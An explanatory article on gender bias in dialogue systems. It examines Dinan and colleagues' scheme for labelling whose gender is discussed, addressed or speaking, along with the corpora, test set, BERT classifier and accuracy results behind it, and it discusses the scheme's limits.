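# Gender bias in dialogue systems: classifying it by who speaks, who is addressed and who is discussed, and why detection alone does not reduce it

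## What gender bias in a dialogue system means

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Some carry out tasks, as Apple's Siri does, and others are mainly for chatting. Current systems use language models, which learn from large amounts of text which words tend to follow others. Because people wrote that text, the models also learn how people write differently about women and men, or to them. Such differences are usually called gender bias when they appear in a system's replies, though researchers disagree about which ones count. In 2020 a group at Facebook AI proposed classifying them by whose gender is involved (the person discussed, the person addressed or the speaker) and trained models to infer the gender of each from text.

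### How a dialogue model produces a reply

Each turn in a conversation is an utterance, and everything the model receives before it answers is the context. The context may be one message or a long exchange. It may also begin with a persona, a short description of the character the model plays, such as "I love fishing". Personas make a chatbot more engaging and consistent, but they can also carry gender bias into the conversation, as *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019) points out.

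Retrieval and generative dialogue systems were both common in 2019. In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019) trained one of each on about 2.5 million message-reply pairs from Twitter. The retrieval model chose the best match from 500,000 utterances written by people. The generative model composed its own replies, as today's assistants do.

A generative model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

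P(reply | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that came next in the recorded conversations more probable. If most sentences about nurses in those conversations continue with "she", then "she" gets a high probability after "the nurse said that".

The drawing step is called sampling, and its settings affect bias. One setting, temperature, sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose "she" has a probability of 70% and "he" 30%. The program writes "she" 70% of the time at temperature 1, about 84% at 0.5, and nearly 99% at 0.2. Replies can therefore be more lopsided than the probabilities behind them. Those probabilities may also be more lopsided than the training text, because generative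 models tend to over-produce the most common patterns in their data. Rios-Sialer (2026) discusses this tendency as mode collapse in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*.

Developers usually train a dialogue model on a large, general collection of text and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, more specific set. For current assistants, this later training has several stages. OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, learns first from example answers, then from pairs of answers in which one is preferable, and finally from tasks whose results a program can check. The model's gender bias can change at any of these stages.

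### Words that are gendered by meaning and by statistics

Some words, such as "mother", "he" and "king", refer to one gender by definition. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) call these explicitly gendered in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, the paper that proposed the three-way scheme. They call words such as "nurse" and "doctor" statistically gendered, because these can refer to anyone but occur more often with one gender. This difference in frequency often reflects a real one, such as the fact that most nurses are women.

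A simple ratio expresses how strongly a word leans:

P(word | gender) / P(word)

One measure of a word's gender bias compares how often the word occurs in texts about one gender with how often it occurs overall. Dinan and colleagues computed this ratio for Wikipedia, keeping only words that appear more than 500 times. The adjectives most over-represented in biographies of men included "vain" and "Sicilian", and those most over-represented in biographies of women included "feminist" and "uneven". The ratio doesn't distinguish between a word like "feminist", where one can guess at a reason for the association, and a word like "uneven", where there is no obvious reason.

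### Difference and harm

The sentence "she is a nurse" is true and unobjectionable when it describes a woman who is a nurse. If a model writes it about most of the women it describes, each sentence is still unobjectionable on its own, but the output as a whole gives a false and narrow picture of what women do.

A model could match the very high share of nurses who are women and still get the small share of women who are nurses badly wrong. Most recent tests look at the first proportion, by naming an occupation and leaving the gender open. For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 write short narratives about people in 15 occupations. The odds that the person was a woman were 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. In *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg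 and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote texts that left a person's gender open, and added "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Kotek and colleagues collected the rewrites in April 2025, but the OLMo results show the same pattern in a newer model.

Whether all this counts as bias depends on the definition. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a literature review, traces one meaning to statistics, possibly to Ronald Fisher, for whom bias was the gap between an estimate and the true value. Dinan and colleagues use "statistical gender bias" in a similarly neutral sense, for differences in text that correlate with gender. Ideally, they say, texts about women and men would not differ, so even the best possible classifier could only guess the gender, and random performance would show that a dataset was free of gender bias.

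Bias can also mean harm. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. They argued that calling something bias is a value judgement, so researchers should spell out what behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They separate allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group, portrays it less favourably or leaves it out. Many of the papers did not explain the harm clearly or address the harm they gave as a motive. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues also quote vague statements, including a warning by Liu and colleagues that discriminatory replies would hurt "the user experience", which does not specify whose experience or how.

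Some later work does define what it means by bias. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), a study of models that make yes-or-no decisions, includes a "bias statement". The statement treats an output as biased if it changes when only a person's stated gender changes. It also names the possible harm, which is that five of the six models would disadvantage men if an application acted on their answers.

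Not every difference is harmful, and removing some would be a mistake. The United States draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that treated the two alike would be wrong about the law. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models rest on equal treatment, so a model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on them. Their objection also applies to the ideal of text from which a classifier can only guess gender, because such text would have lost its accurate statements about women and men along with its stereotypes.

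Whether a model counts as biased depends on the standard of comparison. A model that makes most of its nurses women is biased relative to an even split but may be about right relative to labour statistics. Gadhia and colleagues use labour statistics as a point of reference, but explicitly not as a target. They found that OLMo 3 assumed a woman more often than those figures would predict in all but the most male-dominated occupations.

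### Four activities under one name

Research on "gender bias" covers four kinds of work, and papers often slide from one to another.

Classifying gender in a text is the least ambitious of these tasks. A classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "masculine", "feminine" or "neutral". Its accuracy is the share of test texts it labels correctly. This figure means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would reach, which is 50% for two equally common labels and 33% for three. An uneven test set can also make accuracy misleadingly high. If 90 of 100 texts are about men, a program that always answers "masculine" scores 90%, so careful researchers calculate the accuracy for each label separately and then take the average. The right label for "she is a nurse" is "feminine", which doesn't indicate whether the sentence is fair.

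A bias detector, whether a person or a model, judges whether a text is prejudiced or stereotyped. Dinan and colleagues tried this in 2019 on LIGHT, a set of conversations that crowdworkers had written for a fantasy adventure game. Three annotators read every persona, and just over 2% of the personas were flagged by at least one annotator. They all passed a mother who spends every day looking after her eight children and always keeps "a happy smile". One such character is hardly offensive, but the personas as a whole mentioned men 1,238 times and women 439 times, an imbalance that no annotator could have flagged by reading them one at a time.

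Imbalances of this sort become visible only when someone measures bias across many texts, which for a dialogue model means many replies. Liu and colleagues give an example from their retrieval model. Told that "he" has a cute laugh and smile, it answered that he really is the sweetest. When "she" replaced "he", it answered, "She cute but she is also kinda evil." The difference within a single pair could be an accident, so they compared replies across 300,000 pairs of inputs.

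Researchers often use a classifier to measure gender bias. Gadhia and colleagues had a second language model label the gender of the main character in thousands of narratives. On 9,600 narratives for which they had specified the gender themselves, the label matched 90.5% of the time. Errors in the remaining 9.5% carry over into any results calculated from the labels.

The fourth activity is mitigation, which means changing the model, its training data or its output so that users receive less biased replies. The other three activities leave the model unchanged. A developer can label every reply correctly, pick out the prejudiced ones and measure the overall imbalance precisely without changing how often the model writes "she is a nurse".

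Reducing bias takes more than classifying, judging and measuring it. At a minimum, someone must decide which difference should shrink and find a way to change the system's replies accordingly. After each later stage of OLMo 3's training, the odds of a female character were higher than in the base model, 2.31 times as high after the first of these stages and 3.14 times as high after the last. Carpenters and mechanics were still the characters least likely to be women. The developers were not specifically trying to correct the gender balance, so this was not a failed attempt to do so, but it shows that the overall odds can change a lot while stereotypes about occupations remain.

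### Why researchers used word lists, and what the lists miss

Before 2020, researchers almost always measured bias with word lists, according to van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*. They collected pairs such as "he" and "she" or "dad" and "mom", counted the masculine and feminine words in a body of text, and compared the totals. This method needs no labelled training data, and anyone can check the result by hand. Dinan and colleagues used it in 2019 to find that 73.4% of the gendered words in LIGHT were masculine, against 50.05% in ConvAI2, a collection of everyday small talk.

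A count of gendered words covers little of the text and can miss bias in the rest. Gendered words made up 0.94% of all words in LIGHT and at most 2.07% in any of the six datasets in that study. The persona of a girl in LIGHT includes the line "I regularly clean and cook dinner", which the researchers thought plainly biased although it contains no gendered words.

Longer lists help only partly. Some grade words instead of sorting them into two categories. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites one, based on film scripts, that places "bride" at 0.84 on a scale from −1 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine). A graded list can include "nurse", but a word missing from the list still gets no score. The choice of words can itself be biased, which is the main warning that van der Togt and colleagues set out to re-examine. Most lists also cover only women and men, leaving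 out people who are neither.

Gendered pronouns are the most dependable entries on any word list, but they are sometimes absent. Of the narratives that OLMo 3 wrote about characters of a stated gender, 15.9% were in the first person and had no gendered pronoun. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), a study of stories from ten language models, had the same problem and also found it hard to tell whom "she" refers to in a story with several characters. The study used the characters' names instead.

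A classifier can still detect gender in a text after explicitly gendered words are removed. In 2020, Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier with three labels on Wikipedia text, and it reached an average accuracy of 81.8%. When they removed names and a list of gendered words and trained it again, it still reached 73.3%, compared with 33% for guessing. The list may have missed a few explicit words, but much of the signal must come from ordinary vocabulary that counting "he" and "she" would not capture.

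A count also ignores a person's role in the conversation. "Mother" adds one to the feminine side in "my mother rang", "thank you, Mother" and "speaking as a mother", although the woman is the topic of the first, the listener in the second and the speaker in the third.

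## Three dimensions: speaking about, to and as someone

Dinan and colleagues proposed in 2020 giving every utterance three gender labels instead of one. ABOUT is the gender of the person under discussion, TO is the gender of the person addressed, and AS is the gender of the speaker or writer.

### Why each role has its own label

Dinan and colleagues include the ABOUT dimension because people describe women and men differently. They cite research on texts such as letters of recommendation for medical faculty, which used different adjectives for women and men, and other studies that found differences in verbs.

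People also adapt how they speak to their listeners, to show solidarity or to keep a distance, which is the reason for the TO dimension. For example, the researchers expected that a man might talk about hair styles or beard care differently with another man than with a woman, though they had not measured this.

Their argument for AS mixes audiences' reactions with speakers' word choices. On reactions, they cite a study of race in which annotators were much less likely to flag certain posts as offensive after learning that the author spoke a dialect associated with a particular racial group. On word choice, they cite evidence that gender affects the adjectives and verbs people use to describe themselves. A classifier given only the text can detect the word choices but not the reactions.

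Attempts to identify authors from their style are much older. Dinan and colleagues trace them, in the preprint of their paper, to the nineteenth-century logician Augustus de Morgan, who suggested telling authors apart by their average word length. Modern programs can often guess an author's gender, partly because women and men tend to write about different subjects. A program that labels a text feminine on AS may therefore be responding to its topic. The researchers see this as another reason to distinguish AS from ABOUT, though it also makes the two harder to separate in practice.

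One gender can speak or be addressed more than another, whatever the conversation is about. *You Talkin to Me?* (2026) finds that men dominate film screenplays both as speakers and as the people addressed. A study of how the scripts describe women would miss this. But screenplays are stylised, and whether everyday conversation has the same pattern remains an open question. The screenplay study also counts turns, whereas the 2020 scheme is meant to capture differences in wording.

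### Masculine, feminine, neutral and unknown

Each dimension has four possible labels: masculine, feminine, neutral and unknown. Neutral is for characters who have a non-binary identity or who have no gender by definition, such as a talking tree. Unknown is for someone who may well have a gender that the text doesn't reveal, such as the speaker of "Hello!" If that speaker later mentions being a father, the AS label changes from unknown to masculine.

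Dinan and colleagues give the example "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", which is masculine on TO and feminine on AS. They don't give it an ABOUT label, and it is debatable whether it needs one, since Jane mentions only herself and John. Suppose John replies, "Nice to meet you! My brother has mentioned you." The labels for this reply depend on whether the reader has seen the greeting.

| Dimension | Jane's greeting | John's reply, read alone | John's reply, read after the greeting |
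|---|---|---|---|
| ABOUT | none given | masculine | masculine |
| TO | masculine | unknown | feminine |
| AS | feminine | unknown | masculine |

A reply can also be neutral on one dimension and gendered on another. "The talking tree would like a word with you, madam" is neutral on ABOUT, feminine on TO and unknown on AS.

### Changing one dimension and leaving the others

Separate labels are useful to anyone who runs a chatbot with a persona. The operator may want to leave AS alone, as Dinan and colleagues point out, and still have the bot speak to and about everyone in a similar way. For example, a bot that plays a grandmother should still sound like one, but it shouldn't give Maria simpler instructions than Mark for changing a tyre (a difference on TO) or describe female engineers by their looks (a difference on ABOUT). Removing every trace of gender from its replies would remove the persona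 as well as the unequal treatment.

Some differences in the TO dimension are also worth keeping. In Spanish, "welcome" is *bienvenido* to a man and *bienvenida* to a woman, so a bot that used the same word for both would make a grammatical mistake with one of them. The 2020 scheme covers only English, where this rarely comes up.

### Bias as a difference in word frequency

Dinan and colleagues define bias as a difference in distribution, and their ideal is text from which a classifier could predict gender no better than chance. The preprint makes an exception for explicitly gendered words, such as pronouns and names. The published version omits this exception, which is necessary because a classifier can always label "she rang" correctly from the pronoun. Its accuracy could fall to chance only on texts without such words.

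The ideal also suits ABOUT better than AS. The same researchers stress that people use language to construct their own gender identities. If nobody could tell women and men apart by how they speak, people would largely have stopped using language this way, which isn't obviously an improvement.

They measure such differences word by word with the ratio P(word | gender) / P(word). A ratio of 1 means the word doesn't lean towards that gender, and a ratio of 2 means it is twice as common for that gender as overall.

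Suppose biographies of men contain 9 million words and biographies of women contain 1 million, and "danced" occurs 900 times in the men's biographies and 600 times in the women's.

P(danced | women) = 600 / 1,000,000 = 0.0006

P(danced) = 1,500 / 10,000,000 = 0.00015

Ratio for women = 0.0006 / 0.00015 = 4

The same calculation for men gives about 0.67. "Danced" leans feminine even though most of its occurrences are in biographies of men, because there is so much more text about men. This imbalance also limits the highest possible scores. With these totals, a word that occurred only in men's biographies would score 1.1, and one that occurred only in women's would score 10. The ratio can rank words within one gender, but scores for men and women are not on the same scale. Wikipedia is about as lopsided as the invented example, with roughly ten passages about men for every one about a woman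 in the researchers' data.

In the Wikipedia table, the ten verbs most over-represented in women's biographies include "danced", "kisses", "cooking" and "modelling". The men's list includes "finance", "presiding" and "oversee". Among adverbs, the women's list includes "romantically", "emotionally" and "happily", and the men's includes "soundly" and "convincingly".

The women's lists also include "steamed", "towed" and "aground", probably because articles about ships, which writers often call "she", were mixed in with the biographies by mistake. The neutral lists include "volcanic", "forested" and "inland", so many of the neutral pages seem to be about places rather than people. A ratio for single words also misses meanings that depend on combinations of words. Dinan and colleagues note that "bag" is an insult to an elderly woman only when it follows "old".

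### What a sentence implies about a group

In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) started from what a statement implies about a group of people. Their main example is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Most listeners would infer that women are less qualified, although the speaker never says so.

To collect such inferences, crowdworkers read 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. They recorded whether each post was offensive, whether its author meant to offend, and whether it was sexual. If a post seemed potentially offensive, they also recorded whether it targeted a group and, if so, named the group and wrote down the implied stereotype in a few words. Finally, they judged whether the author might belong to that group, because a reclaimed slur or a joke at one's own expense can come across differently from an outsider's insult.

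These judgements are harder to make than gender labels. Three workers judged each post, and pairs of them agreed 76% of the time on whether it was offensive. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. Workers agreed 94% of the time on whether the author belonged to the group, but alpha was only 0.17 because the answer was nearly always no.

Models that Sap and colleagues trained on the answers were fairly good at recognising offensive posts, but often produced a generic stereotype about the group instead of the one the post implied. In one post, someone who had never noticed the hundreds of films without female characters complained about all-female casts, and the model did not identify any target group.

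The 2020 scheme labels both the remark about lowering standards and "We should hire more women" as feminine on ABOUT and unknown on TO and AS. Sap and colleagues' questions separate the two sentences, because only the first implies that women are less qualified.

Their questions are less useful for detecting a pattern made up of inoffensive sentences. Workers would probably find the cheerful mother of eight from the LIGHT personas inoffensive, and so never reach the question about stereotypes. The ABOUT label would at least let researchers count how often such characters are women. Dinan and colleagues consider the two approaches fully compatible, which seems right, since each detects something the other misses.

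### A gender label does not show unfairness

The scheme does not distinguish fair sentences from unfair ones, but other definitions of bias do include unfairness. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists two: systematic unequal treatment based on gender, and language that shows a preference for or prejudice against one gender. The sentence "she is a nurse" meets neither definition on its own.

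In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) makes a similar objection to older tests that measure associations between words. Detecting an association does not show that it is harmful, and a single score hides whether the problem is a stereotype, a slur or a lack of text about some group. Calado gives the example "A programmer must always carry his laptop with him". Both this sentence and "Mark must always carry his laptop with him" are masculine on the ABOUT dimension, but only the first assumes that programmers are men.

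A generated reply can have the intended label and still be plainly sexist. When the researchers set a model to produce text that was feminine on ABOUT, one sample reply began, "She's a girl. She can't be a superhero!!!"

Dinan and colleagues partly anticipated this. In a footnote to the preprint, they warn that "bias" often refers to disparities that are objectionable for societal reasons, and say they use the word only in its traditional sense. They see a sensitive classifier as a way to measure progress towards text without statistical gender bias. In the published version, they refer readers to Blodgett and colleagues for the wider debate about what counts as bias.

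This answer is consistent, but the name "gender bias classifier" is still too strong. The abstract describes "detecting gender bias in arbitrary text", and a reader who missed the footnote could easily mistake a feminine label for a finding of prejudice.

### Close to binary in practice

Four labels are more than is usual in the field. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, surveyed 176 papers on gender bias in language technology. Of the first 126 they collected, 93.6% treated gender as binary, as did 82% of the 50 they added later. They count the 2020 scheme among the more inclusive methods. According to *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), most research on gender bias still compares cisgender women and men, whose gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth. Researchers usually treat bias against other people as a separate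 subject.

In practice, however, the scheme barely accounts for people who are neither men nor women. The training data contained no neutral examples for TO or AS, the new test set contained only masculine and feminine examples, and the classifiers have no "unknown" output. The neutral label also groups non-binary people with non-human characters such as talking trees.

A mixed category like this can easily contain few of the people it was meant to include. In their own earlier work, Devinney and colleagues set up a category for people who were neither men nor women, but it turned out to be mostly about mixed groups because their news texts hardly mentioned non-binary people. They noticed early enough to collect other texts.

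Even the gender labels for John and Jane are guesses based on their names. A name indicates only the gender of most people who have it, and this can vary by country. Jean is usually a man's name in French and a woman's in English. Devinney and colleagues recommend asking people to state their own gender where possible, but that isn't possible for most of the text a language model learns from.

Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) examine the consequences of such guesses in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, for which they surveyed non-binary people. They describe a cycle of erasure in which society fails to recognise non-binary genders, datasets and models reflect this failure, and the technology then helps perpetuate it.

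In another footnote, Dinan and colleagues acknowledge the importance of all gender identities and argue that the subject needs "a more nuanced investigation than is feasible using naïve crowdworkers". That may explain why the test set, which crowdworkers wrote, has only two labels, but it is a weaker reason for putting non-binary people in the same category as trees.

### Race and other identities

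The scheme covers only gender, but the effects of gender can depend on a person's other identities, an effect researchers call intersectionality. Some of the work that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed deals with the "Angry Black Woman" stereotype, which an analyst would not find by studying women in general and Black people in general and combining the results. The scheme labels both a text about a Black woman and a text about a white woman as feminine on the ABOUT dimension. If a model described women as favourably as men on average but described Black women as angry, these labels would not reveal it.

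In the preprint, Dinan and colleagues call such interactions "crucial considerations" but leave them for follow-up work, and in the published version they say they intend to incorporate them in future. Sap and colleagues cover far more groups, with 1,414 named in their annotations, but covering many groups does not by itself show how identities interact. Devinney and colleagues found that even papers on several kinds of bias almost always analysed each kind separately.

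## How the gender classifier was built and how accurate it is

A classifier learns from labeled text, and in 2020 no collection of text had gender labels for all three dimensions. Dinan and colleagues therefore combined eight collections, or corpora, that could each supply labels for one or two dimensions. They looked for varied kinds of text that were free to use and from which they could work out the gender of someone involved.

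### Eight corpora with labels of uneven quality

| Corpus | Kind of text | Dimension | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | encyclopedia articles | ABOUT | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million | – |
| Image Chat | chat about a picture | ABOUT | 39,000 | 15,000 | 154,000 | – |
| Funpedia | Wikipedia sentences in a chattier style | ABOUT | 19,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | – |
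| Wizard of Wikipedia | conversations about an article | ABOUT | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Yelp | restaurant reviews | AS | 1 million | 1 million | – | – |
| ConvAI2 | small talk | AS and TO, each | 22,000 | 22,000 | – | 86,000 |
| OpenSubtitles | film dialogue | AS | 149,000 | 69,000 | – | 131,000 |
| OpenSubtitles | film dialogue | TO | 95,000 | 45,000 | – | 209,000 |
| LIGHT | fantasy role-play | AS and TO, each | 13,000 | 8,000 | – | 83,000 |

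Some dimensions have far more data than others. Wikipedia alone supplies 12 million examples for ABOUT, while TO has only about 205,000 examples with a known gender.

The Wikipedia labels come from pronouns. The researchers used a program that recognises names to find pages whose titles looked like people's names, counted "he", "she" and "they" on each page, and gave every paragraph the label of its page. A paragraph about a woman's father on her page therefore counts as text about a woman. They labelled Funpedia and Wizard of Wikipedia in a similar way and meant to keep only material about people, but some material on other subjects remained. In a sample row from the data that Dinan and colleagues released, someone asks whether the other person knows anything about Krav Maga, a martial art, and the label is masculine.

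For Image Chat, a captioning program described each picture, and the researchers took the gender label from the caption. One caption mentions a young girl with a pink umbrella. People who chat about that picture may well discuss the umbrella and never mention the girl, so an accurate caption can still give the conversation the wrong label.

The Yelp labels are also predictions, made by a classifier that an earlier team had built to infer reviewers' gender. Dinan and colleagues kept only the reviews for which its predictions had very high confidence scores. Their own classifier therefore learned partly to reproduce another classifier's predictions, on reviews where gender was probably easiest to predict.

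The labels for the three dialogue corpora are based on the characters' genders. Annotators read the ConvAI2 and LIGHT personas and marked a gender where they could, for example when a persona included "My name is Bob". In OpenSubtitles, the researchers inferred each character's gender from family terms such as "daughter" and statistics on American baby names. They assumed a character was speaking to whoever spoke next, or to the previous speaker if nobody did. This works when two people are talking but can fail when a third joins in.

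Many personas do not indicate gender. About two thirds of the ConvAI2 examples and four fifths of the LIGHT examples have no known label for AS or TO.

### A test set of rewritten conversations

Because the training labels were so noisy, the researchers hired crowdworkers in the United States to write a more reliable test, which they called MDGENDER.

In the first stage, pairs of workers held conversations. Each worker played a persona whose description indicated a gender, which gave the workers a reason to reveal the gender of the speaker and listener. Each pair also received part of a Wikipedia biography so that they had someone to talk about.

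In the second stage, other workers rewrote each utterance so that most people would guess a particular gender on a particular dimension. One worker made "How are you doing today Jahsim?" masculine on TO by adding "Mr." before the name. Another made a chef's introduction masculine on AS by adding that the speaker was also an NFL player. A rewrite that mentioned coffee with "my friend" would not pass as feminine on ABOUT, because it doesn't show that the friend is a woman.

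The workers then rated how confident someone else would be in guessing the gender, as "certain", "pretty sure" or "unsure". The ratings were meant to separate explicit cues from statistical ones. In the preprint, Dinan and colleagues illustrate a statistical cue with a speaker who has just come back from football practice. Most people would guess a man, but women also play and coach football. The ratings don't separate the two kinds reliably, since the worker who wrote about the chef and NFL player chose "certain".

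The finished set has 785 rewrites for ABOUT, 793 for TO and 767 for AS, split almost evenly between masculine and feminine. Dinan and colleagues treat these labels as the correct answers, but some of their examples are doubtful. One worker, asked to make a bee farmer named Alexsandro sound like a woman, added "How about you ma'am?", which reveals the listener's gender instead. The worker was "certain". In the picture of the annotation screen, someone asked to make an utterance be about a man wrote "nice to meet you too, David!", which is addressed to a man. Evidently, even people who had just read the instructions could confuse the dimensions.

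About 67% of the workers said they were men, 18% women and 0.2% non-binary, and the rest preferred not to say. The feminine examples may therefore largely show how men imagine women talk. In the preprint, Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that people might play another gender unnaturally, and they leave the question for later research.

### What the public release omits

The data for retraining the classifier is hard to assemble. A copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, omits the Wikipedia corpus, by far the largest. According to the script that loads this copy, Hugging Face's *md gender bias* (2020), the texts from ConvAI2, LIGHT, OpenSubtitles and Yelp have only ABOUT labels, which a classifier inferred. Their original AS and TO labels are missing, so the only examples with those labels are the 2,345 rewrites of the test set, excluding the ones for ABOUT.

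The same script mixes up the files for Image Chat. A user who asks for the training portion gets the test file, which has about 10,000 examples, and the 338,000 training examples appear under "validation".

On their project page, Dinan and colleagues offer the Wikipedia data and the trained classifier, but list the OpenSubtitles data as still to come. They say they report the workers' own genders only as totals, to protect privacy. But the Hugging Face version of the test set has a field for the worker's gender in every row, although in the sample row it contains "no answer".

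### From an utterance to a label

Dinan and colleagues built the classifier on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT processes a whole text at once, whereas a chatbot's model predicts the next token. They used the smaller standard version, which has 12 layers and represents each token as a list of 768 numbers.

BERT first splits a greeting such as "Hey, John, I'm Jane!" into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each. Every layer then adjusts each token's list according to the tokens around it, so the list for "John" can reflect that the name follows "Hey", and the list for "Jane" that it follows "I'm". Finally, the program combines the lists into a single one, called a vector, that represents the whole greeting.

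The possible labels also become vectors. To find out whom the greeting addresses, a user supplies three candidates: TO:masculine, TO:feminine and TO:neutral. The classifier scores each candidate with a dot product, which means multiplying the text's vector and the label's vector number by number and adding up the results:

score(label) = t₁ × l₁ + t₂ × l₂ + t₃ × l₃ + …

It then ranks the candidates by score and returns the top one. For the AS dimension, the user supplies the three AS labels instead, and the same model compares them with the same greeting. One classifier can therefore cover all three dimensions.

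This design is a bi-encoder, because the text and the label go through the model separately. A cross-encoder instead reads the text and a candidate label together. *BERT Ranker*, part of the documentation for ParlAI, the dialogue software that the researchers used, describes cross-encoders as usually more accurate but slower when there are many candidates. A bi-encoder is faster because it can calculate the candidates' vectors once and reuse them. With only nine labels, speed would hardly have been a problem, and a cross-encoder might have been somewhat more accurate.

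During training, the program converts the scores into probabilities:

P(label | text) = exp(score of label) / sum of exp(score) over the candidates

Suppose the scores for the greeting are 4 for TO:masculine, 1 for TO:feminine and 0 for TO:neutral. The probabilities are then about 94%, 5% and 2%. The training penalty, called cross-entropy, is −ln P(correct label). Masculine is correct here, so the penalty is only 0.07. If feminine had been correct, it would have been 3.07, and training would have changed the model's weights much more.

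### Missing labels and lopsided ones

More than 80% of the Wikipedia examples are masculine. To stop the classifier from favouring that label, the researchers repeated examples with the rarer labels until all the labels were equally common. Each passage about a woman therefore had to appear about ten times as often as one about a man, but the repeats added no new information about how people write about women.

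The researchers handled missing labels in two ways. For ABOUT, they trained a classifier on the first four corpora in the table and used it to label the other four. These imputed labels can be poor. For example, one ConvAI2 speaker in the data from Dinan and colleagues is "getting ready to do some cheetah chasing to stay in shape". The sentence is only about the speaker and doesn't reveal their gender. The classifier chose masculine with a probability of 65% when it had to choose between two genders, and neutral with a probability of 45% when that was also an option. The researchers excluded imputed labels when they calculated accuracy, but the classifier still learned from them.

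For TO and AS, they assigned masculine or feminine at random and switched these labels from one pass through the data to the next. An utterance such as "Hello!" might be masculine on the first pass and feminine on the second. If the classifier gives masculine a probability p and feminine the remaining 1 − p, its average penalty is:

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when p is 50%. It rises to 1.20 at 90%, so training pushes the classifier towards an even split whenever the text gives no clue. The researchers could keep examples of unknown gender without adding an "unknown" label.

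The top label alone doesn't show how uncertain the classifier is. "Hello!" is still labeled masculine or feminine, however small the difference between the two probabilities. To identify labels that are close to guesses, a user has to keep the probabilities and set a minimum.

### Accuracy on the rewritten conversations

Dinan and colleagues trained one classifier for each dimension and a fourth, the multitask classifier, for all three. They tested all four on the rewritten utterances. The table shows the average of the accuracies for masculine and feminine examples, in percent.

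| Trained on | ABOUT | TO | AS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABOUT only | 70.43 | 44.44 | 67.75 | 60.87 |
| TO only | 50.12 | 49.39 | 50.41 | 49.97 |
| AS only | 46.97 | 57.27 | 78.21 | 60.82 |
| All three | 62.59 | 78.25 | 72.15 | 71.00 |

The published table gives the multitask classifier an overall score of 67.13, but its three component scores (62.59, 78.25 and 72.15) average 71.00. The table's other three overall scores are correct. The data description on Hugging Face repeats the 67.13 figure, which makes the classifier look worse than it was.

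With fewer than 800 examples for each dimension, the margin of error on each result is about three and a half percentage points either way. The classifier can also choose "neutral", which is never correct on this test, so it can score below the chance level of 50% without systematically mistaking one gender for the other.

Training on all three dimensions greatly improved accuracy on TO but reduced it on the other two. The researchers describe the loss as small, but it was almost eight points for ABOUT and six for AS. The whole improvement in the mean comes from TO, where the single-task classifier had learned almost nothing. It labelled nearly everything masculine, getting 95% of the masculine examples right but only 3% of the feminine ones.

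The paper also concludes that single-task classifiers can't transfer to other dimensions, so gender must appear differently in each. The results only partly support this. The TO classifier failed on its own dimension, so its failure on the others is not evidence about how the dimensions differ. The ABOUT classifier reached 67.75% on AS, not far below its 70.43% on ABOUT. One plausible reason is that people who want to sound like a man or a woman often describe themselves, which makes the speaker the topic as well.

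The low multitask score on ABOUT is surprising, because many of these rewrites contain "he", "she" or a name. A simple count of gendered words might have done better, but the researchers didn't report one for this test.

### Accuracy on ordinary text

The multitask classifier's accuracy varied widely across the test portions of the original corpora. The last column gives the chance level, which depends on whether a corpus has two labels or three.

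| Corpus | Dimension | Accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | ABOUT | 77.22 | 33 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | ABOUT | 76.55 | 33 |
| Funpedia | ABOUT | 76.20 | 33 |
| Image Chat | ABOUT | 51.09 | 33 |
| Yelp | AS | 69.50 | 50 |
| LIGHT | AS | 58.65 | 50 |
| LIGHT | TO | 60.20 | 50 |
| OpenSubtitles | AS | 58.12 | 50 |
| OpenSubtitles | TO | 57.01 | 50 |
| ConvAI2 | AS | 54.83 | 50 |
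| ConvAI2 | TO | 53.63 | 50 |

ABOUT is the easiest dimension on these corpora, probably because the texts are full of names and pronouns. It was the hardest on the rewritten utterances, where TO was the easiest. The classifier scored 78.25% for TO on sentences people rewrote to make the listener's gender obvious and 53.63% on ordinary small talk, an especially large difference.

A person would also struggle to label much of ConvAI2 by gender. An utterance about the weather, for example, doesn't reveal that the speaker's persona is an old woman. The classifier also favoured feminine labels on this corpus. When classifying the speaker's gender (AS), it labelled 66% of the feminine utterances correctly but only 44% of the masculine ones.

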